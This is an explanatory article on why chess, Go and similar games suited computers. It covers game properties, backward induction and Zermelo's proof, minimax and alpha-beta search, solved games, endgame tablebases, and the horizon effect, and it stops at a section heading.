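# Why chess, Go and similar games of perfect information suited computers

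## What kind of games chess and Go are

Chess and Go are board games for two players, who take turns and can both see the whole board. Neither game uses dice or cards. Go began in China more than 3,000 years ago, and millions of people still play it. People have long taken skill at either game as a sign of a powerful mind, and researchers in artificial intelligence used first chess and then Go to measure their progress. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

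When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, no machine could clear a dinner table or follow a children's story, abilities that people don't regard as signs of a powerful mind. One common explanation is that chess and Go belong to a narrow class of games whose properties suit computers. That class has a precise definition, and the explanation depends on its details.

### How the two games work

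A chess game starts with sixteen pieces a side on a board of 64 squares. Each kind of piece moves in its own way (bishops along diagonals, rooks along rows and columns), and a piece that lands on an enemy piece removes it from the board. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that no legal move can answer. Games can also end in a draw, for instance by stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack. In its Laws of Chess, FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, says that no set of laws can cover every situation and leaves the rest to an arbiter's judgement. Arbiters need that judgement for clocks, touched pieces and bad behaviour, but not for deciding how a piece may move.

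Go starts with an empty grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills a string's last liberty captures the whole string and takes it off the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. The winner is, roughly, the player whose stones occupy or surround more points. Moving first is an advantage, so the concise rules of the American Go Association, AGA (1991), give White 7½ points in compensation, with the half point included to prevent draws.

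A Go game can be scored even if the players disagree about which stones to remove at the end. Players usually stop while the board still holds some "dead" stones, which could not escape capture, and they agree to remove these before counting. If they disagree, they play on. If they still disagree after both have passed again, every stone left on the board counts as alive. A program can skip the agreement and play until it has captured the stones it classifies as dead.

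### The properties of such games

A game has perfect information if each player, when moving, knows everything that has happened in the game so far. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, but poker is not, because the players cannot see each other's cards.

A game has complete information when the players know the rules, the options open to everyone and what each outcome is worth to everyone. Poker players have complete information, although they can't see each other's cards, because they all know the deck, the betting rules and that everybody wants the chips. When two people haggle over a used car, both hear every offer, but they lack complete information because the seller doesn't know how much the buyer would be willing to pay. Chess and Go players have both complete and perfect information.

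Four more terms complete the definition. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero, so White's score determines Black's. A game is deterministic if it involves no chance, and alternating if the players take turns, each seeing the last move before replying. It is finite if play must eventually end.

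Chess is finite because FIDE's laws prevent players from continuing for ever, for example by moving their rooks back and forth. The game is automatically a draw once the same position has appeared five times, or once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A player may claim a draw earlier, after three appearances or 50 moves. The web page *The longest possible chess game* gives the maximum as 8,848.5 moves, which would take more than six days under FIDE's standard time control.

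Writers disagree about whether games with dice have perfect information. In backgammon, both players see every roll, but neither can predict the next one. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that some people count backgammon as a game of perfect information because nothing is hidden. It meets the definition above, since chance is a separate property. Games with simultaneous moves do not, because each player must choose without knowing the other's choice.

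The table compares seven games on these properties. In Stratego, a war game, players cannot see the ranks of the enemy's pieces. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their written orders at the same time.

| Game | Players | One number gives the result for all? | Hidden from a player when moving | Chance | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | Yes | Nothing | None | Alternating |
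| Go | 2 | Yes | Nothing | None | Alternating |
| Checkers | 2 | Yes | Nothing | None | Alternating |
| Backgammon | 2 | Yes | Nothing | Dice | Alternating |
| Poker | 2 or more | Only with two players | Other players' cards | Shuffled deck | Alternating |
| Stratego | 2 | Yes | Ranks of enemy pieces | None | Alternating |
| Diplomacy | 7 | No | Other players' orders and private deals | None | Simultaneous |

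Plaat classifies poker as non-zero-sum. For two players that seems wrong, because one player wins exactly what the other loses unless the house takes a cut. With three or more players, wins and losses still balance, but a single number is no longer enough to give everyone's result.

### Why a position includes some history

The arrangement of pieces on the board does not always determine which moves are legal. Castling in chess is the standard example. The king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook crosses to the king's other side, which is allowed only if neither piece has moved before. When White's king and rook are on their starting squares, White still has the right to castle if neither has moved, but not if the rook moved away and came back, even though the board looks the same in both cases.

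The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, therefore put five things into a chess position:

- where the pieces stand
- whose turn it is
- whether the kings and rooks have moved
- what the last move was
- how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move

The last move matters because a pawn can capture an enemy pawn en passant only immediately after that pawn has advanced two squares. Shannon ignored the draw by repetition for simplicity. To apply that rule, a program must also remember earlier positions, and FIDE treats two positions as the same only if the same player is to move and all the possible moves are the same.

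Go has its own version of the problem, the ko. Black captures a single white stone, and the capturing stone then has only one liberty, the point it has just emptied. If White could retake at once, the board would return to its previous position and the players could repeat the captures indefinitely. So White has to play somewhere else first, or pass. Each rule set is definite about what a player may do, but they differ in which repetitions they ban. AGA rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier full board with the same player to move. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) uses a stricter version that bans every repeated board, whoever is to move. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture, and a game that falls into a longer loop has no result.

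For a program, a position is everything that determines how the game can continue: the pieces or stones, whose turn it is, and any history the rules make relevant. In *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, Hsu (2024) counts the location of a ko as part of a Go position. All this history is public, and a program can keep track of it with a few numbers and a list.

### How large the games are

A game tree is a diagram that starts from one position and connects it to each position that a legal move can produce. Each of those positions branches in the same way, until the end of every possible game. A ply is one move by one player, and the branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. Plaat gives the conventional figures of around 35 for chess and 250 for Go.

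Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, based on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's counts from master games. A move by White and a reply by Black can then be played in roughly 1,000 ways. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, so the number of variations is about 1,000^40, or 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to find its first move. His figures actually give about 10^106 years.

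With 35 moves a turn instead of 30, the same calculation gives 10^123, the figure Hsu lists for chess. For Go, Hsu lists 10^360, which is the result of 250 choices at each of about 150 plies. Both figures are for games of ordinary length. The rules permit vastly more games, because players don't have to move the game toward an end. On a 2-by-2 Go board, only 57 arrangements of stones are legal, but Tromp and Farnebäck report that 386,356,909,593 different games are possible.

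There are fewer possible positions than possible games, because many different orders of moves lead to the same position. Shannon estimated that chess has 10^43 positions. Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* now puts the number of legal positions at about 4.8 × 10^44. Tromp explained in a 2025 forum post, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, that this estimate is based on a random sample of 2 million positions. For each one, Tromp and several helpers either constructed a game that reached it or proved that no game could.

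In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 1.74 × 10^172 arrangements of stones. An arrangement is legal if every string has a liberty. According to MathWorld's *Go*, Tromp found the exact number of legal arrangements in January 2016. It has 171 digits and is about 2.08 × 10^170, a little over 1% of the total. A full Go position also includes whose turn it is and which boards have already occurred, so the number of positions is larger.

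Such numbers understandably discouraged people. Looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the work by more than 1,000 in chess and by 62,500 in Go, so even a computer a thousand times faster could not look that much further in the same time. Shannon also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position, and dismissed it as equally impractical. If strong play required searching the whole tree, no computer would ever play strongly. Human masters did not search the whole tree either, which suggested that they had some other ability that nobody knew how to program. Go looked so much harder than chess that, as Plaat recalls, experts before AlphaGo's match expected top-level computer play to be at least ten years away.

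### Measuring strength

Claims about how well a program plays usually come as Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A rating means little by itself. The useful quantity is the difference D between two players' ratings, which predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that closely matches the official tables:

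E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a player rated 2,000 meets one rated 1,800, the rating difference D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) also gives 0.76 for a 200-point gap, but for a 400-point gap it gives 0.92, while the formula gives 0.91. A player's rating then rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

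Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. Magnus Carlsen's record FIDE rating of 2,882 and a rating of 3,500 on a list of chess engines (programs that choose moves) are therefore on different scales, and neither measures how far the player is from perfect play.

### Shannon's reasons and the argument they led to

Chess machines are older than computers. The Maelzel Automaton, a famous exhibition piece, had a chess master hidden inside. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a genuine chess machine, which could force checkmate with a king and a rook against a lone king. Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted a general-purpose computer to play the whole game. He wrote that the project was perhaps of no practical importance but might help solve other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating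 a melody.

He gave four reasons for starting with chess:

1. The problem is sharply defined, both in the moves allowed and in the goal.
2. It is not so simple as to be trivial, nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution.
3. People generally believe that good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by the word.
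4. Chess proceeds in discrete steps, which suit a digital computer.

The sharp definition and the discrete steps are properties of the game. The judgement that chess was hard but not too hard was a prediction that turned out well. The point about thinking explains why people would care about the result, but has no bearing on whether the machine would succeed.

Add the properties of perfect-information games to Shannon's reasons, and they grow into a fuller argument for why computers did so well at chess and Go. It has six premises:

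1. The rules are exact, and a computer can apply them cheaply.
2. Nothing is hidden, so the position alone fixes its value, meaning the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there.
3. With two opposed players, one number is enough to describe the result, and a program can assume that the opponent will play as well as possible.
4. There are no dice, every game ends, and nobody can dispute the result.
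5. Visible features of a position, such as which side has more pieces, allow a usable estimate of its value.
6. The standard to beat was human play, not perfect play.

The first four follow more or less directly from the kind of game that chess and Go are, but the last two are not part of the definition. A game can be zero-sum and deterministic, with perfect information, and still give no visible hint of who is ahead until the last few moves. Chess does give hints, but Shannon considered them rough. He wrote that the usual principles of good play, which are generalisations from experience, "only have a kind of statistical validity", and thought that probably any of them had counterexamples.

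Premise 6 is a fact about people. Shannon dismissed perfect chess as impractical and merely legal chess as trivial, and aimed for a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player. That standard depends on how well people play, which the rules don't determine. If chess masters had played almost perfectly, computers would have overtaken them much later than 1997, even with the same rules and the same hardware.

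## Why every position has a definite value, and what it costs to find it

A short proof shows that every position has a definite value in a finite game with perfect information, no chance and two opposed players. In chess, this means that every position, even those that players call unclear, is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with perfect play. For most positions, nobody can say which.

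### Working backward from the end

A smaller game shows the method. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With no matches left, the player to move has just lost. With one or two, the player to move takes everything and wins. With three, both possible moves leave the opponent one or two matches, so the player to move loses. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. Continuing this way shows that the player to move loses when the number of matches is a multiple of three and wins otherwise.

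This method, backward induction, works for chess in principle. A game scores +1 if White wins, 0 if it is drawn and −1 if Black wins. The proof must show that every position has a number V such that White can guarantee a score of at least V and Black can hold White to at most V.

1. If the game is over, the rules give the result, and that result is V.
2. Since the game is finite, there is a limit to how long play can last from any position. Deal first with the positions from which it can last at most one more ply, then with those from which it can last at most two, and so on. By the time a position's turn comes, every position one move away from it already has a value.
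3. If White is to move, V is the highest of those values. White gets it by choosing the move that leads there. White can't count on more, because after any other move Black can hold White to the value of the new position.
4. If Black is to move, V is the lowest of those values, for the same reason with the colours exchanged.

After finitely many steps the induction reaches the starting position. Programmers often merge steps 3 and 4 into one formula, which Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes as

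V(p) = max over all legal moves m of −V(p·m)

Here p·m is the position after move m, and V is now the value for the player to move. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who just moved.

The proof uses all the properties of such games. Exact rules determine the legal moves and the final results. Because the game is finite, the induction has a place to start. Without chance, each move leads to a single position (with dice, the proof still works if it averages over the rolls). Perfect information lets White pick the best move for this particular position. A player who can't tell two positions apart, because the opponent's cards are face down, has to make the same move in both. Step 4 needs opposed interests, since otherwise Black's best move might not be the one that is worst for White. The proof also needs the players to take turns.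 In rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose at once, there is no best choice because every choice loses to something.

### What Zermelo did and did not prove

Textbooks usually credit this result to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who asked in a 1913 paper on chess whether mathematics could define the value of a position without vague notions such as "the perfect player". Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it, though many textbooks say the proof used it. Zermelo allowed endless games, which he counted as draws, so there was no last move to work back from. The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

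Zermelo cared more about how long a forced win can take. He argued that White never needs more moves than the game has positions. In a longer win, some position would occur twice, and White could win sooner by playing the first time as he did the second time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed that this argument has a gap, because Black doesn't have to reply the same way both times.

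*Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b* (Larson, 2008) reconstructs a better argument that Zermelo sent König. Suppose the longest forced win takes White 100 moves. After White's first move, Black has a reply that leaves White needing 99 more moves, then 98 after the next, and so on down to one. These positions, including the first, are 100 different positions, so a forced win can't take more moves than there are positions.

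Larson also finds a step missing from the more famous claim. Zermelo assumed that if White cannot hold out beyond a certain number of moves, Black can force a win within that number. This is true, but it is what he needed to prove. Another Hungarian, László Kalmár, supplied a full proof in 1928–29 for a wide class of games, including some with infinitely many positions.

Applying backward induction to chess as people played it was still a problem because, as Ewerhart (2001) pointed out in *Backward Induction and the Game-Theoretic Analysis of Chess*, the game was strictly infinite. Before FIDE added the automatic draws in 2014, two players who never claimed a draw could carry on for ever. Ewerhart showed that the result for the infinite version follows from the result for the finite one.

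### Why the route to a position does not matter

The proof derives a position's value only from what can happen next, so two games that reach the same position by different routes have the same value from then on. As Schwalbe and Walker explain, Kalmár proved that a player who can force a win with a strategy that uses the whole history of the game can also force one with a strategy that uses only the current position. Poker is different because an opponent's earlier bets are evidence about their cards.

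Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a program saves an enormous amount of work by not searching that position again. For example, White can advance the queen's pawn two squares, wait for Black to bring out a knight, and then advance the bishop's pawn beside the queen's pawn, or move the two pawns in the other order. Programs therefore keep a transposition table, which stores, for each position searched, the value found, the depth of the search and the best move. Chess has far more possible games than positions, so nearly all of its game tree consists of positions that also appear elsewhere in the tree.

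A position's value doesn't depend on how the players reached it, so programmers can also divide the positions among a thousand computers, or have one computer work out an endgame years before anyone plays it.

The repetition rule complicates the use of the table. If the table stored each position together with all the earlier ones, two routes would hardly ever lead to the same entry, so chess engines usually leave earlier positions out and check for repetitions separately. This occasionally produces a wrong score, but engine programmers accept that because the table saves so much time.

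### Minimax

No program can start at the end of every possible chess game and work back to the first move. Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few plies. An evaluation function estimates the values of the positions where the search stops, and the program works back from these estimates as if they were final results. This way of choosing a move, which assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible, is called minimax.

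Shannon illustrated it with a tree two plies deep. White has three moves (A, B and C) and Black has three replies to each, so the tree ends in nine positions, called leaves. Each leaf has an estimate, which is positive if White is better off. After each White move, Black picks the reply with the lowest estimate, which gives +1 after A, −7 after B and −6 after C. White picks the highest of the three and plays A. The other two leaves under B would not change this choice however good they were for White, because Black would not pick them.

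Plain minimax is slow. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about 10^9 evaluations. Even at one microsecond per evaluation, a very optimistic speed in 1950, each move would take more than 16 minutes.

### Alpha-beta search

Most of those evaluations are unnecessary. In Shannon's tree, suppose the program has examined all three replies to A, so White is sure of at least +1. It then turns to B and first examines the reply worth −7. Black can already hold White to −7 or less after B, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. If it also starts with the reply worth −6 after C, it can skip the other two replies there as well.

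| White's move | Value after Black's best reply | Leaves examined | Leaves skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | A1, A2, A3 | None |
| B | −7 | B1 | B2, B3 |
| C | −6 | C1 | C2, C3 |

This method, called alpha-beta search, examines five of the nine leaves and gives the same answer as before. In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the best result White is already sure of elsewhere, and beta is the best result Black is already sure of. The program abandons a position as soon as it can show that one of the players would avoid it.

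Several people came up with the idea independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed it in 1975. They considered a tree with exactly b moves in every position and a depth of d plies. In the best case, alpha-beta search examines this many leaves:

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean that d/2 rounds up in the first term and down in the second. For Shannon's tree, b is 3 and d is 2, so the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 leaves. According to *Minimum Proof Graphs and Fastest-Cut-First Search Heuristics*, this number of leaves is both necessary and sufficient, so no method could establish the value of such a tree from fewer.

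The formula has two terms because a proof of the value has two parts. Suppose White moves first and the value is +1. The first part shows that White can get at least +1. The program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it must check every reply by Black, which makes b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. The second part shows that Black can stop White from getting more. The program needs only one good reply at each of Black's turns, but it must check every move by White, which makes b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves. The two parts share only the leaf that both players reach by playing their best moves, and the −1 avoids counting it twice.

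A single number can describe a position's value for both players because they want opposite things. In *Multi-player Alpha-beta Pruning*, Korf agrees with an earlier finding that, in games with more than two players, a program can't skip whole branches unless it makes further assumptions about the scores.

The table below shows the saving in time for a search of 12 plies, or six moves by each side, at 126 million positions a second, about Deep Blue's average speed in 1997. The middle row uses a common textbook approximation, b^(3d/4), for moves examined in random order.

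| Method | Branching factor 35 (chess) | Branching factor 250 (Go) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimax | 3.4 × 10^18 leaves, 850 years | 6.0 × 10^28 leaves, 15 trillion years |
| Alpha-beta, random order | 7.9 × 10^13 leaves, 7 days | 3.8 × 10^21 leaves, 960,000 years |
| Alpha-beta, best case | 3.7 × 10^9 leaves, half a minute | 4.9 × 10^14 leaves, 45 days |

At its best, alpha-beta search roughly doubles the depth that a program can reach in a given time. This brings an otherwise impractical search comfortably within the time limits of a tournament chess game, but it isn't enough for Go. In the half-minute a chess program needs to search 12 plies deep, an equally fast Go program would reach about 7, and only if it could evaluate a Go position as quickly as a chess position.

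In real games, a program may search more or fewer positions than the formula predicts. The number of legal moves varies from position to position, and no program always tries the best move first, but a transposition table lets a program skip repeat searches of positions that the formula counts repeatedly.

### Looking at the best moves first

Everything in the bottom row of that table depends on the order of the moves. If the program had taken Shannon's three moves in the order B, C, A, it could not have skipped anything. After B, White would be sure of only −7. Every reply to C is worth at least −6 and every reply to A at least +1, so no reply would rule out the new move as an improvement on the earlier ones.

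A program that already knew the best move wouldn't need to search, but trying a rough guess first gets most of the benefit. Chess programs try captures early because a capture often refutes a bad move. They also give early tries to moves that have just refuted another move in a neighbouring part of the tree.

The best guesses come from shallower searches. With iterative deepening, the program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies deep, then three, and so on. Each time, it first tries the moves that came out best in the previous search, which it finds in the transposition table. In the ideal case with 35 moves per position, the eleven searches from 1 to 11 plies add only about 56% to the work of the 12-ply search, while random ordering would multiply the work of that search by about 21,000. Iterative deepening also means that the program always has a reasonable move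 ready if its time runs out.

### Solving a game and playing it well

If a search reaches the end of the game, it no longer needs estimates, so the value it finds is exact. Researchers then call the game "solved", a term they use in several senses.

An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. Shannon gave the example of chess with an extra rule that lets a player pass. White can get at least a draw in that game. If Black could force a win from the starting position, White could pass on the first move, become the second player in a mirror image of the same position, and force a win. Both players can't win, so Black has no forced win. The proof doesn't identify any good move other than the pass.

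A similar argument applies to Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A draw is impossible, and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a board of any size, because if the second player had one, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy. Finding the strategy is much harder than proving it exists, and Hsu reports that researchers solved the 9-by-9 board only in 2013.

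A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the value and the best move for every position that legal play can reach. Takizawa, in a paper whose journal version appeared in November 2026, places a semi-strong solution between these two, covering every position that can arise while one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything. The amounts of work in the table are for an ideal tree with b moves per position and a depth of d plies.

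| Kind of solution | What it provides | Ideal cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | Value of the starting position | No general figure | Hex on any board size |
| Weak | Also a strategy that secures that value | About b^(d/2) | Checkers, Othello |
| Semi-strong | Exact values and best replies, even after an opponent's mistakes | At most about d × b^(d/2) | 6-by-6 Othello |
| Strong | Values and best moves for all reachable positions | About b^d | Connect Four, 5-by-5 Go |

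A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta weakly solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of on-and-off computing. Perfect play leads to a draw. The team first worked out the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof took only about 10^14 calculations, because a weak solution can leave out nearly all the bad moves that its own side might make.

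Othello came next. Players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own. The game has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that it too is a draw. The method was to guess the answer and then check it:

1. List all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, counting mirror images and rotations once, and estimate the value of each with Edax, a strong Othello program.
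2. Pick 2,587 of them such that, if the predictions for these are right, the starting position must be a draw.
3. Break these down into about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and have Edax search each of them to the end of the game.

Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years, so the work ran on a supercomputer. Takizawa concedes that the result only just qualifies as a weak solution, because the definition requires a strategy that can be followed with reasonable computing resources. In some positions with 36 empty squares, Edax still needs a lot of computation to find the right move.

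Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next big game to be weakly solved, but thinks this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines. For both checkers and Othello, the number of calculations needed was several thousand times the square root of the number of positions, or somewhat more. If chess followed the same pattern, solving it would take around 10^26 calculations, about 100 million times as many as Othello. Two games are thin evidence for a pattern, though, and positions can repeat in chess but not in Othello. In Go, exact results exist only for tiny boards. Hsu reports that the first player can capture everything on the 5-by-5 board, and that a strong solution has existed since 2024. An analysis from 2015 puts the first player's advantage on the 7-by-7 board at nine points.

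Programs could beat the best human players long before these games were solved. The Othello program Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997, 26 years before anyone knew the game's value. A solution also doesn't guarantee the best results in practice. A program that plays from a weak solution of a drawn game will never lose, but it may only draw after an opponent's blunder has given it a winning position. In a tournament full of weak players, it could finish behind an ordinary engine that sometimes makes mistakes but takes advantage of its opponents' mistakes.

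Exact values also leave out how hard a position is to win. Shannon imagined two perfect players who sit down at a chessboard, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either agree to a draw or one of them resigns. For these players, being a queen ahead is no better than having an extra pawn that is barely enough to win. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who can make mistakes, so an estimate on a finer scale can be more useful than a perfect answer of win, draw or loss.

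### Chess endgame tablebases

For chess positions with few pieces, computers do have strong solutions. They store them in tablebases, files that list the result for every arrangement of certain pieces. To build one, a program works backward in much the same way as the proof does:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move, and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
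2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. Whatever is left is a draw.

The first pass finds the positions that can be won in one move, the next finds those that can be won in two, and so on. Zermelo counted these same layers in the repaired proof. As in his paper, play that could go on forever counts as a draw.

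Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, except positions where a player can still castle. That is about 4.2 × 10^14 positions. In one of these endings the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, ignoring the 50-move rule. The eight-piece set, which is only partly computed, has about 90 times as many positions. The seven-piece tables contain about one in 10^30 of all legal chess positions.

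Chess suits this method because captures are permanent. A seven-piece position can become a six-piece position but not the reverse, so a program can finish the smaller tables first and look up their results whenever a capture occurs. Hsu calls games that shrink in this way convergent. In Go, the number of stones on the board mostly grows, so the end of a game can be as crowded as the middle, and there is no small set of final positions to start from.

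### The theorems about hard games

Two results from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, seem to conflict with the idea that chess and Go suit computers. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess, generalised to boards of n by n squares and without a 50-move rule, is EXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which multiplies over and over as n grows. J. M. Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go under rules that ban only the immediate recapture in a ko. So no method can find the value of every position on every board in time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Unlike much of complexity theory, this doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

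The theorems describe how the difficulty of solving a game grows with the board, but a chessboard is fixed at 64 squares. Any single board size has a finite table of answers, and a theorem about growth can't establish whether that table is small enough to compute. Robson proved in 1984 that generalised checkers is EXPTIME-complete too, yet Schaeffer's team solved checkers on its ordinary board 23 years later.

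The theorems also concern perfect play in every position, including strange ones that mathematicians constructed so that playing correctly amounts to carrying out a long computation. A program that plays Kasparov or Lee Sedol starts from the normal position, never encounters such constructions, and can still win despite mistakes if its opponent makes worse ones.

The theorems rule out a quick formula that gives the exact value of any position on a board of any size, like the one for Nim, a game of taking matches from several piles. Shannon had guessed that ordinary chess has no simple, exact evaluation function because its rules seemed too arbitrary and complicated, so a chess program would have to use an approximate one.

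## Why deep search with a rough evaluation was enough for chess

Shannon's approximate evaluation function starts from the values that chess players commonly give the pieces: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It adds small corrections for weak pawns and for mobility, which is the number of legal moves a side has:

score = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

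Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's: kings (K), queens (Q), rooks (R), bishops (B), knights (N), pawns (P), weak pawns (W) and legal moves (M). Weak pawns are doubled (sharing a column), backward (fallen behind their neighbours) or isolated (without neighbours). A pawn weak in two ways counts twice. The king's 200 is larger than everything else combined, so losing the king outweighs any other gain. Shannon guessed the weights 0.5 and 0.1 and thought experiments should settle such numbers.

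A simple position shows how the formula works. Columns run from a to h and rows from 1 to 8. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on c6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1.0 |
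| Weak pawns (a2 is isolated) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 22 | 20 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | | +0.7 |

The formula puts White ahead by a bit less than a pawn. That is a fair estimate if Black is to move, but badly wrong if White is, because White can force checkmate. The rook goes to d8 with check, Black's only legal reply is to block by moving the bishop to e8, and the rook takes the bishop with checkmate because Black's own pawns leave the king no escape. The formula has no term for this danger, and its score doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

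A three-ply search finds the mate without any extra chess knowledge. Shannon intended the search to deal with immediate threats like this, and the evaluation function to cover advantages that last longer than the variations the program calculates, such as an extra pawn or an opponent's badly placed piece.

### Stopping in the middle of an exchange

The division fails if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, White has captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, so White is 9 points ahead for one ply. A program that applies the formula at that point will score the position as if White had won a queen. For the same reason, a program that looks only one ply ahead will capture a protected pawn with its queen.

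Shannon's remedy was to evaluate only quiet, or "quiescent", positions. The program searches further if any piece is attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend it, or if the opponent can give check. Shannon suggested searching every line at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

Later programs split the work into two searches. The main search covers every legal move to a fixed depth. A quiescence search then continues from each position at the bottom, but follows only captures and perhaps a few checks. The player to move may decline to capture and accept the current evaluation. Suppose the score is 0 and White's queen could take a protected pawn. Taking it raises the score to +1, but Black's recapture lowers it to −8, so the quiescence search leaves the score at 0.

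This second search stays small because every capture removes a piece. A sequence of captures therefore has to end, and most end after a few plies. But a player can sometimes keep giving check for a very long time, so programs limit how many checks they include.

Programs can also extend the main search along forcing lines. They commonly search one ply deeper when a player gives check, since the opponent has few legal replies and the extra ply takes little computation. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, considered the quiescence searches of the time reasonably effective but weak against threats of mate and forks, where one piece attacks two others at once.

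### The horizon effect

A fixed depth limit causes a stranger mistake, in which a program worsens its position to delay a loss past the depth it searches. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). *Chess as Problem Solving*, his 1974 thesis, works through an example in which a program searches three plies ahead and then tries captures.

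A black pawn is attacking White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, another black pawn will advance and trap it, and the program's search shows that the bishop is lost. The program then finds an alternative, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the three-ply search ends. No capture wins the bishop at that point, because Black must first make the quiet pawn move that traps it, and the quiescence search doesn't include quiet moves. The program therefore scores the line as losing only a pawn, although White will still lose the bishop as well.

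On the next turn the search finds the problem again, and the program may give up something else to delay it. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Marsland gives an example in which even an eight-ply search is too shallow. A bishop attacks Black's queen, and Black puts four pawns in the bishop's way, one after another. The bishop takes them all, and the search ends with the queen apparently safe.

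The effect can also make a program take an advantage too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promoting to a queen. If White pushes it at once, Black can give up a knight for it, and White must then force mate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Making two bishop moves first would force the pawn through safely, but that benefit lies beyond a three-ply search, so the program pushes the pawn immediately.

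Some programs of the time searched a promising new line two plies further before trusting it. This exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, but not one that takes two. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon further away could not cure the problem. He was right in the strict sense that a longer delaying sequence can always defeat a deeper search. But delaying sequences of ten plies are rarer than those of two, and an opponent has to see further to exploit them. A program can therefore beat people without eliminating its horizon, as long as the horizon is far enough away that they seldom benefit from it.

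### Searching every move or only the promising ones

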